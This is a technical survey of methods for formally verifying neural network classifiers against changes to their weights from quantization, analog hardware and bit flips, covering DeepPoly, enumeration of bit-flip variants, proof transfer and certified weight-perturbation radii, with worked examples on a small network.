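# Formal Verification of Neural Networks Against Changes to Their Parameters: Earlier Approaches and Their Limits

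## What it means to verify a network whose parameters may change

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output satisfies a stated condition on every input in some set. Testing cannot establish this when the set is infinite, because it covers only the inputs tried. Most work in the field aims to prove that a small change to an input, such as a perhaps malicious change to an image's pixels, does not change the network's answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 works on how to prove this, and treats the network's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, as known constants.

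A network's parameters can change after training. Engineers round them to fewer bits so that the network fits on a small device. Analog chips reproduce them only approximately. Radiation or an attacker can flip a bit in the memory that holds them. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, counts all of these among the failures that matter to certification authorities, and observes that the verification literature defines robustness in terms of changes to the input instead. A proof about the trained network does not carry over to the altered one. A smaller set of methods therefore aims for proofs that also cover the altered networks.

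### The network and the question

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, and adds a bias to get a number z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the neuron then outputs max(0, z). The final layer skips this last step and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The network's parameters, written θ, are all its weights and biases.

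The margin m(θ, x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, for parameters θ and input x. The network classifies x correctly as long as the margin is positive. With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest of the pairwise margins, which are the differences between the correct class's score and each other class's score. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) analyse how these pairwise margins behave when the weights change in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*.

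A network small enough to check by hand makes the definitions concrete. It comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, who built BFAVerifier, a tool for proving that flipped bits cannot change a prediction. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases other than zero:

h₁ = max(0, −0.7·x₁ − 0.3·x₂), h₂ = max(0, 0.3·x₁ + 0.7·x₂)

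y₁ = −1·h₁ + 0·h₂, y₂ = (6/7)·h₁ − (1/7)·h₂

On the input (1, 1), the two hidden sums are −1 and 1, so the hidden values are 0 and 1. The scores are 0 for class 1 and −1/7 for class 2, so the network's output is class 1, with a margin of 1/7.

Verification usually fixes the parameters at their trained values θ₀ and checks whether the margin m(θ₀, x) is positive for every input x in a region X. The annual competition for verification tools uses problems of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines a problem instance as a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. In the small network, when both inputs range between 0.5 and 1.5, the first hidden sum is always negative, so h₁ = 0. The second lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the margin, which is h₂/7, is at least 1/14, and class 1 wins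 on the entire square of inputs.

Once the parameters may change, a second set enters. The perturbation set W contains every list of parameter values that the guarantee must cover, and the question becomes:

for every θ in W and every x in X, is m(θ, x) > 0?

Wurm states the problem in this form, with any linear condition on the outputs in place of the margin, and pairs it with the attacker's question of whether some θ in W and some x in X together produce an unsafe output. A counterexample is therefore a pair (θ, x), and one altered network that fails on one input refutes the whole claim. This holds however unlikely the alteration is, because the guarantee assumes nothing about which alteration will occur. The problem reduces to ordinary verification of a fixed network when W contains only θ₀, and to checking whether a single prediction stays safe under every change in W when X contains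 only one input.

### From stored bits to weights

Which changes belong in W depends on how a device stores the parameters. Quantization replaces each real-valued parameter by an integer of Q bits. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, every layer has a quantization step Δ, the real-valued distance between two neighbouring integers:

Δ = (largest absolute weight or bias in the layer) / (2^(Q−1) − 1)

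The stored integer is the parameter divided by Δ and rounded to the nearest whole number. When the network runs, the device multiplies the integer by Δ to recover an approximation of the original. With Q = 4, Δ is the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 7. That weight is 0.7 in the hidden layer and 1 in the output layer, so Δ is 0.1 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer.

The memory holds each integer in two's complement, a binary format in which the leading bit counts negatively. For four bits the places are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1. The pattern 0111 is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 1111 is −8 + 7 = −1. In general, the bits v_Q … v_1 stand for

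−2^(Q−1)·v_Q + 2^(Q−2)·v_(Q−1) + … + 2·v_2 + v_1

The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper leaves out the bit just below the leading bit, which is the sign bit. This is evidently a mistake, since their own values include the omitted bit. The table below gives the eight weights of the small network, recomputed by hand, and its last column gives each weight after its sign bit is flipped.

| Weight | Trained value | Stored integer | Bits | Value in use | After sign-bit flip |
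|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | −0.7 | −7 | 1001 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| x₂ to h₁ | −0.3 | −3 | 1101 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 0.3 | 3 | 0011 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0.7 | 7 | 0111 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| h₁ to y₁ | −1 | −7 | 1001 | −1 | 1/7 |
| h₂ to y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | −8/7 |
| h₁ to y₂ | 0.8 | 6 | 0110 | 6/7 | −2/7 |
| h₂ to y₂ | −0.2 | −1 | 1111 | −1/7 | 1 |

Before quantization, the weight from h₂ to y₂ was −0.2 and the margin on (1, 1) was 0.2. Rounding alone reduced that margin by more than a quarter, to 1/7 (about 0.14), but did not change the prediction.

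A bit flip can have a larger effect. If the sign bit of that same weight flips, 1111 becomes 0111, the stored integer goes from −1 to 7, and the weight goes from −1/7 to 1. On the input (1, 1), the hidden values are still 0 and 1 and the score of class 1 is still 0, but the score of class 2 is now 1, so the network incorrectly predicts class 2. Flipping any one of the other three bits instead changes the weight to −5/7, −3/7 or −2/7, which lowers the score of class 2 and widens the margin of the correct prediction.

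Counting its four zero biases, the network has twelve four-bit parameters, so there are 48 possible single-bit flips, few enough to check by hand on one input. Five of them change the prediction on (1, 1). Two of these five are in weights. One is the flip just described, and the other flips the sign bit of the weight from h₂ to y₁, changing the weight from 0 to −8/7. The remaining three are in the output biases. A sixth flip raises the bias of class 2 by one quantization step and produces an exact tie, so the margin is no longer positive. The other 42 flips, including all those in the hidden layer, leave class 1 ahead. Lower bits matter as well as sign bits, because the margin here is only one quantization step and flipping a lower bit of a bias can be enough to eliminate it.

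### The shapes of the perturbation set

Rounding and analog imprecision move every parameter a little, so the natural W is a box, in which each parameter has its own interval around its nominal value and all of them may move at once. In *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar call a network whose weights and biases are intervals instead of numbers an interval neural network. For rounding to the nearest integer, the interval extends half a step in either direction. In *NNV3*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) translate rounding to 10, 9, 8 and 7 bits into changes of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of a layer's weight range, which is half a step in each case.

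For rounding, a box covers more networks than necessary. Rounded weights have definite values, so the rounded network is a single point inside the box. A proof for the box must cover every other network in it too. If that proof fails, we still don't know whether the rounded network satisfies the property. A box better describes analog chips, where nobody knows the exact weights and they may differ from one chip to the next.

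A norm ball limits the overall size of the change, so W contains every θ within a distance ε of θ₀. Under the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single parameter, the ball is a box with equal sides. Under the L₂ norm, or Euclidean distance, one parameter may move by ε if the others stay fixed, but if all P parameters move by the same amount, each may move by at most ε/√P. In a network with 110,000 parameters, that is about ε/330. An L₂ guarantee with a seemingly large ε can therefore cover only very small changes to each weight when all the weights change together.

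Bit flips instead make W a finite set of isolated points, some of them far from θ₀. Zhang and colleagues define the attacker by the number of parameters it may alter, one by default, and the maximum number of bits it may flip in each. Flipping the sign bit of a Q-bit parameter moves it by 2^(Q−1) steps, slightly more than the largest absolute parameter in its layer. At 8 bits this is 128 steps, so a stored 85 becomes −43. Rounding moves a parameter by at most half a step, so the worst flip is 256 times as large as the worst rounding error. A guarantee that only just covers rounding therefore falls far short of covering the worst flip. The gap can be much larger for parameters in the usual 32-bit floating-point format. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 0.078125, which a single flipped exponent bit turns into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴.

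If W is finite and X holds a single input, running each altered network once settles the question, and no verification theory is needed. A network with 110,000 8-bit parameters has 880,000 possible single-bit flips, so testing them all is tedious but feasible. This approach fails when X is a region or W is a box, because no number of runs can cover every case.

Some networks use a stored value more than once. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image, and each filter weight acts at every position. With a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 grid, one stored weight serves four connections, and a fault in memory changes all four identically. Wurm therefore defines W over stored parameters and keeps a separate record of which connection uses which parameter. A verifier that lets the four copies vary independently still covers every real fault, but it also covers many that cannot happen,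 so it may fail to prove a true property.

### What "proved" and "unknown" mean

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or produces a counterexample. Meng and colleagues explain that verification is NP-hard even with fixed weights, so in practice a tool usually gives up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time, and recent tools tend to give up completeness. The scoring rules of the 2026 competition also favored soundness over completeness. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, while "unknown" lost none.

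Incomplete verifiers are fast because they use relaxation, which replaces the set of behaviours that can occur with a simpler set that contains all of them and possibly some impossible ones. If every behaviour in the simpler set is safe, the network is safe too, so the method is sound. If the simpler set contains a failure, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce it.

For example, if an attacker may flip one bit in one of the four hidden weights of the small network, there are 16 possible altered networks, and class 1 wins in all of them on the input (1, 1). A verifier may replace these 16 points with the smallest box that contains them. One sign flip can raise the weight from x₁ to h₁ to 0.1, and another can raise the weight from x₂ to h₁ to 0.5, so the box also contains a network with both changes, which no single flip can produce. In that network, the first hidden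 sum is 0.6 instead of −1, the scores are −0.6 and about 0.37, and class 2 wins. A verifier that works with the box must therefore answer "unknown", even though class 1 wins in every network the attacker can produce.

How much precision a relaxation loses depends on its design, and the differences can be large. Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar, the weight-perturbation method of Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (*ModelStar*), against two earlier methods on 100 images of handwritten digits, with changes of 0.2 per cent of the weight range in one layer. ModelStar proved 69 of the predictions safe, while one of the earlier methods proved 13. The network and the permitted changes were the same, so the 56 additional proofs come from the tighter analysis, not from greater robustness. The experiment does not show whether the 31 predictions that ModelStar left unproved are safe.

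Soundness also depends on the arithmetic a verifier assumes. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. Ladner and colleagues describe how this gap caused problems in earlier competitions. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted only a slightly stronger version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to satisfy its conditions exactly, but they concede that the validity of a counterexample very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the computation.

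A proof about rounded weights does not necessarily hold for a chip that calculates with integers throughout, because the same stored integers can be used in different kinds of arithmetic. BFAVerifier assumes that the device converts the stored integers back to floating-point numbers before computing anything. The method in NNV3 can represent weight rounding as intervals, but Tumlin and colleagues note that it does not yet model inference in fixed-point arithmetic, where the intermediate results are rounded too.

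### Why a weight change differs from an input change

A verifier for input changes cannot simply accept an uncertain weight as an additional input, because weight changes affect the network differently. If x₁ changes by d, the first hidden sum changes by −0.7·d and the second by 0.3·d, where the multipliers are known constants. ReLU then either passes each sum on or replaces it with 0, so for fixed weights the whole network is piecewise linear. But if a weight changes by d, the sum it feeds changes by d times the activation arriving on that connection, and this activation may itself be unknown.

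With a single input and changes in only one layer, the activations entering that layer are fixed numbers, so its sums depend linearly on the weights. For this case, Tumlin and colleagues compute the possible outputs of the altered layer without over-approximation. A bias never introduces a nonlinear term, because the neuron adds it without multiplying it by anything.

Let the inputs range over the square from 0.5 to 1.5 again, so that h₁ = 0 and h₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Let the weight w from h₂ to y₂ be a symbolic parameter, meaning an unknown within an interval, here from −5/7 to 1, which contains every value that a single flip can give it. The score of class 2 is now w·h₂, a product of two unknowns. This product is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each factor while the other stays fixed, but not in both together. At w = −5/7 and h₂ = 0.5 the product is −5/14, and at w = 1 and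 h₂ = 1.5 it is 3/2. Halfway between these points, at w = 1/7 and h₂ = 1, a linear function would equal the average of the two values, 4/7, but the product is 1/7. If weights in further layers are also uncertain, the scores can contain products of several unknown weights, even for a single known input.

Because each of these weights is multiplied by a hidden value, whether a fault is harmful also depends on the input. On (1, 1), the hidden value h₁ is 0, so the weights from h₁ to the two scores have no effect. On (−1, −1), the hidden values are 1 and 0, the scores are −1 and 6/7, and class 2 wins. The sign flip that overturned the prediction on (1, 1) changes nothing on this input, because the altered weight multiplies 0. To declare a weight harmless, a verifier therefore has to bound the product of the weight and the hidden value over all of X, and the linear constraints that exact verifiers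 use when the weights are fixed cannot express that product directly.

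## DeepPoly: bounds for fixed weights, repeated for each altered network

When the weights are fixed and the inputs range over a region, a common way to prove a prediction safe is to compute bounds layer by layer, ending with a bound on the margin. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, DeepPoly, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* and tested it on image classifiers with up to 88,500 hidden units. DeepPoly cannot represent uncertain weights, but it can still give guarantees against bit flips if someone runs it on every network the flips can produce. Zhang and colleagues used this approach as the baseline for evaluating BFAVerifier.

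### Four bounds for each neuron

DeepPoly splits each hidden neuron into two variables, the sum z before the ReLU and the output h after it. For each variable, it stores lower and upper bounds that are linear in earlier variables, along with numerical lower and upper bounds. The numerical bounds are quick to use, but only the linear bounds record how the variable depends on earlier ones.

A weighted sum plus a bias is an affine function, so DeepPoly needs no approximation for it. For z = 0.3·x₁ + 0.7·x₂, the lower and upper linear bounds are both the sum. Convolutional layers are also affine, so DeepPoly handles them the same way.

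The approximation enters at the ReLU. Suppose that z lies between the numbers l and u. There are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and DeepPoly records exactly that.
- If l ≥ 0, the output always equals z, and again the bounds are exact.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU bends somewhere inside the interval and no linear function matches it. The neuron is then called unstable. DeepPoly uses the upper bound h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), which is the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, and the lower bound h ≥ λ·z, where λ is either 0 or 1.

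Any λ between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly uses either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

For a ReLU neuron with input z in [−1, 2], the upper bound on its output h is (2/3)·(z + 1). This is exact at both ends and loosest at z = 0, where it allows 2/3 although the true output is 0. The area between the bounds is 3 if the lower bound is 0 and 1.5 if it is z, so DeepPoly uses h ≥ z. The numeric lower bound for h then becomes −1, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues accept this because their method requires the numeric bounds to contain everything that the linear bounds allow.

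DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound for each unstable neuron, although h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are both true. If it kept both, a later sum containing p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination of the neurons' bounds.

### Back-substitution

DeepPoly finds a variable's numeric bounds by starting from its linear bounds and replacing each earlier variable in them with that variable's own linear bounds, working back one layer at a time until only the network's inputs remain. It then inserts the extreme values of the inputs. Singh and colleagues call this back-substitution. For a lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each variable that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. For an upper bound, it does the reverse.

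DeepPoly also bounds the margin by back-substitution, starting from a new variable for each difference between the correct class's score and another class's score. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference is at least −1, which is too low to prove that the first score is always higher. But the same hidden value contributes equally to both scores, so it cancels in the difference, and back-substitution gives a lower bound of 1.

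Now let both inputs of the small four-bit network lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and write z₁ and z₂ for its hidden sums. Then z₁ lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so h₁ = 0, and z₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₂ = z₂. The margin of class 1 is

−(13/7)·h₁ + (1/7)·h₂ = (0.3·x₁ + 0.7·x₂)/7,

which is smallest when both inputs are 0.8. DeepPoly therefore proves that the margin is at least 0.8/7, or about 0.114. No neuron is unstable here, so this is also the true minimum.

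One of the altered networks gives the relaxation something to do. If the sign bit of the weight from x₂ to h₁ flips, the weight goes from −0.3 to 0.5, and z₁ = −0.7·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ now ranges from −0.44 to 0.04. The neuron is unstable, with the bounds 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 0.44)/12. Because h₁ has a negative coefficient in the margin, the lower bound on the margin uses the upper bound on h₁:

margin ≥ −(13/84)·(z₁ + 0.44) + z₂/7 = (12.7·x₁ + 1.9·x₂ − 5.72)/84.

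This is smallest when both inputs are 0.8, where it is about 0.071. The margin stays positive, so DeepPoly proves the altered network safe. The margin's true minimum is 0.08, at the input (0.8, 1.2). Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.04, because it substitutes h₁ ≤ 0.04 and h₂ ≥ 0.8 without going back to the inputs.

The loss can be much worse, because DeepPoly relaxes each neuron separately and ignores relations between them. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers can prove the robustness of networks that are robust by construction and designed to exploit this weakness. One construction subtracts two ReLUs that share a sum s but have different biases, for instance max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s − 0.5). This difference is never negative. For s between −1 and 1, however, DeepPoly's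 two relaxations combine to the lower bound 0.75·s + 0.25, which falls to −0.5. A proof that depends on the difference being non-negative then fails, and the verifier returns "unknown".

### Where the method needs fixed weights

Back-substitution uses the sign of each coefficient to choose between an upper and a lower bound, and the coefficients come from the weights. If a weight is uncertain, its sign may not be fixed. Under bit flips it never is, because flipping the sign bit of a stored integer turns a non-negative value negative or the reverse, while flipping any other bit leaves the sign unchanged. An interval that covers every possible single-bit flip of a parameter therefore always contains both negative and non-negative values.

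For example, a single flip can put the weight from h₂ to y₂ anywhere from −5/7 to 1, so the coefficient of h₂ in the margin ranges from −1 to 5/7. A lower bound on the margin must use the upper bound on h₂ when the coefficient is −1 and the lower bound when it is 5/7, so neither choice is valid for the whole interval.

DeepPoly has a rule for interval coefficients, although Singh and colleagues designed it to handle floating-point rounding. To account for rounding, a sound implementation has to replace each coefficient with a tiny interval that is sure to contain the exact value. Back-substitution then continues as usual unless the interval straddles zero. In that case, the implementation discards the linear bounds for that term and replaces the whole product with its lowest possible numeric value (or its highest, for an upper bound).

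This rule is sound for large intervals too, but it discards the term's dependence on the inputs. Suppose two hidden values a and b both equal the same input x, which lies between 1 and 2, and the margin is a + c·b, where c is an uncertain coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5. The margin equals (1 + c)·x, so it is never below 0.5. The rule replaces c·b with its minimum, −1, which occurs at x = 2 and c = −0.5, and then minimises a separately, at x = 1. The resulting bound is 0, so the proof fails. Rounding errors give intervals so narrow that this loss hardly matters, but with sign-bit flips the interval for a single weight is at least as wide as the largest absolute weight or bias in its layer.

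The alternative is to find proper linear bounds for the product of two unknowns. Verifiers for recurrent networks, which process sequences and multiply activations with one another, already have to do this. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) encloses the curved surface of such a product between two planes and then applies DeepPoly's back-substitution to the planes. DeepPoly can therefore handle products, given good linear bounds for them. SymPoly, the extension of DeepPoly inside BFAVerifier, derives such bounds for a weight with an interval of possible values, and other methods derive them over whole balls of weights.

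### One run for each altered network

Verification can also avoid uncertain weights. Each network that a bit flip can produce has fixed weights, so DeepPoly can analyse it like any other. The naive method, as Zhang and colleagues call it, lists every combination of flips that the attacker can make, builds the altered network for each, and runs DeepPoly on it over the input region. If every run ends in a proof, no permitted attack can change the prediction anywhere in the region.

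The small network has 48 possible single-bit flips. Applying DeepPoly's rules by hand, with both inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, proves that 40 of them leave the prediction unchanged. Six of the other eight are the flips that overturn the prediction or produce a tie on the central input (1, 1). The last two fail only elsewhere in the region, so a test on (1, 1) alone would miss them. If the weight from x₁ to h₂ changes from 0.3 to −0.5, both hidden values are 0 on the input (1.2, 0.8) and the two scores tie. If the bias of h₂ changes from 0 to −0.8, the same happens on (0.8, 0.8). So all eight flips that DeepPoly could not verify do cause failures somewhere in the region.

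Enumeration has some advantages over methods that treat weights as intervals. It considers only weight values that a bit flip can produce, so any imprecision comes from DeepPoly itself. Shared parameters don't reduce precision either, because every copy of a shared parameter changes in the same way. When a run fails, it is clear which parameter and bit are responsible.

The drawback is the number of runs. For a network with K parameters of Q bits each, an attacker who alters m parameters and flips between 1 and n bits in each can produce

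C(K, m) · (C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n))^m

different networks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The factor C(K, m) counts the choices of parameters, and the sum counts the ways to flip bits within one of them.

One of the handwritten-digit classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has about 109,700 parameters. Stored in 8 bits each, they give the following numbers:

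| Parameters altered | Bits flipped in each | Altered networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 877,600 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 17,771,400 |
| 2 | 1 | about 3.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 1 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

If each run took a hundredth of a second, checking the 877,600 networks in the top row would take less than two and a half hours. Checking every combination of two flips in different parameters would take about 120 years. These times are for a single input region, and the runs must be repeated for each new image. The largest network in the same experiments has about 6.1 million parameters, or 48 million single flips at 8 bits. Enumerating single flips is therefore slow but conceivable on a small network, while enumerating pairs is infeasible on almost any network of practical size. BFAVerifier reduces the number of runs by covering many flips of the same parameter at once.

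Rounding all the weights to 8 bits, by contrast, produces one new network, so DeepPoly has to run only once. On analog hardware, each weight may lie anywhere in an interval, so the altered networks cannot be enumerated.

### Carrying a proof from one network to the next

The naive method analyses each altered network from scratch, even though the altered networks resemble the original. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) notes that almost all verifiers have this limitation, and presents FANC, a tool that reuses parts of the original network's proof.

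FANC relies on templates, which are regions of possible values at some intermediate layer k, such as a box with an interval for each neuron. A template is valid if the verifier can show that every point in it leads to a correct prediction. The verifier can then propagate an input region to layer k and stop there if the resulting bounds lie inside a valid template, because the rest of the proof is already done. Otherwise, it continues to the output as usual.

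To create a template, FANC computes the original network's values at layer k for a given input and expands a box around them for as long as the box remains valid. To reuse the template on an altered network, it compares the two networks' values at layer k on the same input and, where they differ, widens the box along a few dimensions. It then checks that the box is valid for the altered network too. The method needs this check to be sound, because a box that was safe for the old weights may be unsafe for the new ones.

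In an example from Ugare and colleagues, who want to prove the same property on three input regions, a template allows one neuron to range from 0.5 to 3.5 and another from −2 to 1. In one altered network, the bounds for all three regions fall inside the template, so the verifier makes three short runs to layer k and one run from there to the output. In another altered network, the bounds for one region exceed the template's range for the second neuron, and widening the template slightly is enough to contain them.

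Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on classifiers quantized to 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers, and on networks with between 10 and 90 per cent of their weights removed. They used DeepZ, a relative of DeepPoly, as the underlying verifier. FANC proved the same properties as DeepZ alone. Its median speedup over DeepZ was 1.55 times on the quantized networks, with a maximum of 4.1, and 1.48 times on the pruned networks, with a maximum of 2.8.

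The speedup comes from reusing one template for many input regions. To show that no change within a 2 × 2 patch can make a digit classifier mislabel an image, for example, a verifier must examine 729 regions per image, one for each position of the patch. Bit flips instead produce very many networks, with perhaps only one region for each. In that case, running to layer k and then checking the template's validity from layer k to the output takes as much computation as one complete run, so the template saves nothing. The exception is a flip before layer k, which leaves the later layers unchanged, so the old template is still valid without a new check. Even this saves only the later part of each run. If the median speedup for quantized networks carried over to the 877,600 networks with one flipped bit, the work would still equal about 566,000 full runs.

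Later results suggest that the saving is unreliable as well as modest. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates shared between input regions of a single network. They found that careless reuse can make verification slower, and developed a tool, FastCert, that spreads templates across layers and skips them when they are unlikely to help. On average it was 1.3 times as fast as an existing method of reusing templates. One of their tests involved 750,000 queries on ten digit images, with plain intervals as bounds. The existing method's templates covered 28.7 per cent of the cases and gave a speedup of 1.02 over using no templates. FastCert's templates covered 92 per cent, but the speedup was only 1.40. Even near-complete reuse leaves most of the computation to be done, because the verifier must still process every query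 through the early layers.

### Bound propagation in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers that combine bounds with a search have advanced well beyond the original DeepPoly. Troxell and colleagues cite α,β-CROWN as an example of a scalable branch-and-bound verifier, and write that current tools can handle networks with millions of parameters. Branch and bound starts from a relaxation. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether an unstable neuron's sum is negative or positive. In each case that neuron's ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. In the altered network with the weight 0.5, splitting on the sign of z₁ gives lower bounds of about 0.114 and 0.08 for the two cases, so the overall bound rises from DeepPoly's 0.071 to the true minimum of 0.08. With more unstable neurons, the number of cases can double at every split, so good initial bounds remain important.

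Such a verifier could replace DeepPoly in the naive method and would verify some altered networks that DeepPoly leaves undecided. The method would still have to check the same number of altered networks, and each hard one would take longer.

The verifiers themselves may also be unreliable. Troxell and colleagues point out that most verification benchmarks lack known correct answers. Using their own instances, which do have known answers, they found several numerical tolerance problems and one programming error in popular verifiers. Such faults are a greater risk for enumeration than for a single proof, because one wrong "proved" result among 877,600 runs makes the whole guarantee false.

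Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that altered parameters can cause rounding errors that invalidate proofs assuming exact real arithmetic. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still reported 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently when run in 32-bit arithmetic. This certifier bounds the network's overall sensitivity instead of propagating bounds neuron by neuron. However, the failure comes from rounding large intermediate values, which any proof in real arithmetic ignores.

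DeepPoly's interval coefficients protect against rounding errors, but they can limit what it is able to prove. GPUPoly is an implementation of DeepPoly for graphics processors that accounts for rounding, and Murray found that at 32-bit precision it could prove almost nothing on four of his five image classifiers. The classifiers were trained for a different kind of certificate, so the result may not hold for other networks. It is still relevant to enumeration, because Zhang and colleagues ran both the naive method and their own on GPUPoly's code with the rounding protection switched on.

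The annual verification competition is also designed for fixed weights. The 2026 format that Ladner and colleagues describe has no separate way to specify a perturbation set W. A benchmark with uncertain weights would have to represent them as additional inputs to a network that multiplies them by its activations.

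## Certified radii for small changes to many weights

When every weight may drift slightly at once, as on an analog chip, a verifier has to cover all weight values near the trained ones. Several methods place a norm ball around the trained weights and enlarge it until the proof fails. The certified radius is the largest radius at which the proof succeeds, and no smaller change to the weights can alter the prediction.

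### The radius of the small network

Take the quantized small network on the input (1, 1), and let each of the four output-layer weights move by at most ε. The hidden values are still 0 and 1, so the margin of 1/7 is the weight from h₂ to y₁ minus the weight from h₂ to y₂. In the worst case the weight to y₁ falls by ε and the weight to y₂ rises by ε, so

worst margin = 1/7 − 2ε.

This is positive for every ε below 1/14, so the radius is 1/14. The output layer's quantization step is 1/7, so the radius equals half a step, which is the most that rounding can move a weight.

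The original rounding has to be judged from the unrounded network, whose margin of 0.2 gives an output-layer radius of 0.1. Rounding to four bits moves each output weight by at most 1/14, or about 0.071, and does not change the hidden weights because they are already multiples of their step. Since 0.071 is less than 0.1, rounding cannot change this prediction. A single run of the rounded network would also show this, but the radius covers every chip whose output weights stay within 0.1 of their trained values.

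In the quantized network, flipping the lowest bit of an output weight changes it by one full step, which is twice the certified radius of 1/14, and flipping the sign bit changes it by 8/7, which is sixteen times the radius. The certificate therefore covers none of the 16 single-bit flips in the output weights, although 14 of them leave the prediction unchanged. A tighter analysis could not certify a larger radius, because 1/14 is already exact. The failure at that distance requires changing two weights at once, each in its worst direction, which no single flip does.

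The hidden layer tolerates larger changes. If only its weights change and ε is below 1/2, h₁ stays at 0 and h₂ is at least 1 − 2ε, so the margin is at least (1 − 2ε)/7. The radius is therefore 1/2, or five of that layer's quantization steps. It covers all 12 flips below the sign bit, which change a weight by one, two or four steps, but not the sign-bit flips, which change it by eight.

A ball with the same ε for every weight cannot cover sign-bit flips and still be useful. A sign-bit flip moves a weight by more than the layer's largest absolute weight, so a ball large enough to cover it also contains the network in which all of that layer's weights are zero. In a plain feedforward architecture, this zeroed network outputs the same scores for every input, so it predicts at most one class. No verifier, however precise, can therefore certify a ball of this size for inputs of any other class.

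### How Weng and colleagues compute a radius

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compute such radii for deeper networks in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. For a single input x, they seek the largest ε such that the correct class still has the highest score when every weight may change by up to ε. They compute a lower bound on this ε because finding it exactly is hard in general. Wurm proves that verification over a box of weights is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real numbers.

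The main theorem covers changes to the weights of one layer. Earlier layers stay the same, so one ordinary run of the network gives the activations a that enter the altered layer. Each sum in that layer can then differ from its trained value by at most ε·‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. Like DeepPoly, the method then encloses each ReLU between two lines and works back from the scores, but it stops at the altered layer, so the final bounds are linear in the altered weights. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, both lines have slope u/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 2, the area between them is 2, compared with 1.5 for the lines used in DeepPoly.

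A linear function is easy to minimise over a ball. If c is the list of coefficients that the lower bound on a score assigns to the altered layer's sums, the score is at least

its bound at the trained weights − ε·‖c‖₁·‖a‖₁.

The upper bound has the same form with a plus sign. If the lower bound on the correct score exceeds the upper bound on every other score, the method has certified ε. The method searches over ε by bisection, trying a larger value after a success and a smaller one after a failure. Each success is itself a proof, so the search can stop at any time.

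The method bounds each score separately, whereas DeepPoly bounds the difference between scores. This loses some precision, because the bounds on two scores may come from different changes to the weights.

When weights in two layers change, the scores contain products of unknowns, so Weng and colleagues switch to intervals. If an incoming activation has midpoint m and half-width r, and its weight w may change by up to ε, then by their reasoning the product is at least w·m − |w|·r − ε·(|m| + r). Their printed formula for the lower bound adds ε·|m| instead of subtracting it, which is evidently a misprint, since it would make the bound unsound. The analysis keeps the biases fixed for simplicity, but it extends to them. In the small network, letting the two output biases change as well would halve the output-layer radius to 1/28.

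If all eight weights of the small network may change by up to ε, the true radius is still 1/14, because a change in the positive value h₂ rescales the margin without changing its sign. The interval method certifies only about 0.057. It uses the highest value of h₂ to bound the score of class 1 and the lowest to bound the score of class 2, and it assumes that the worst cases of all weights and activations can occur together.

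### Radii in a ten-layer network

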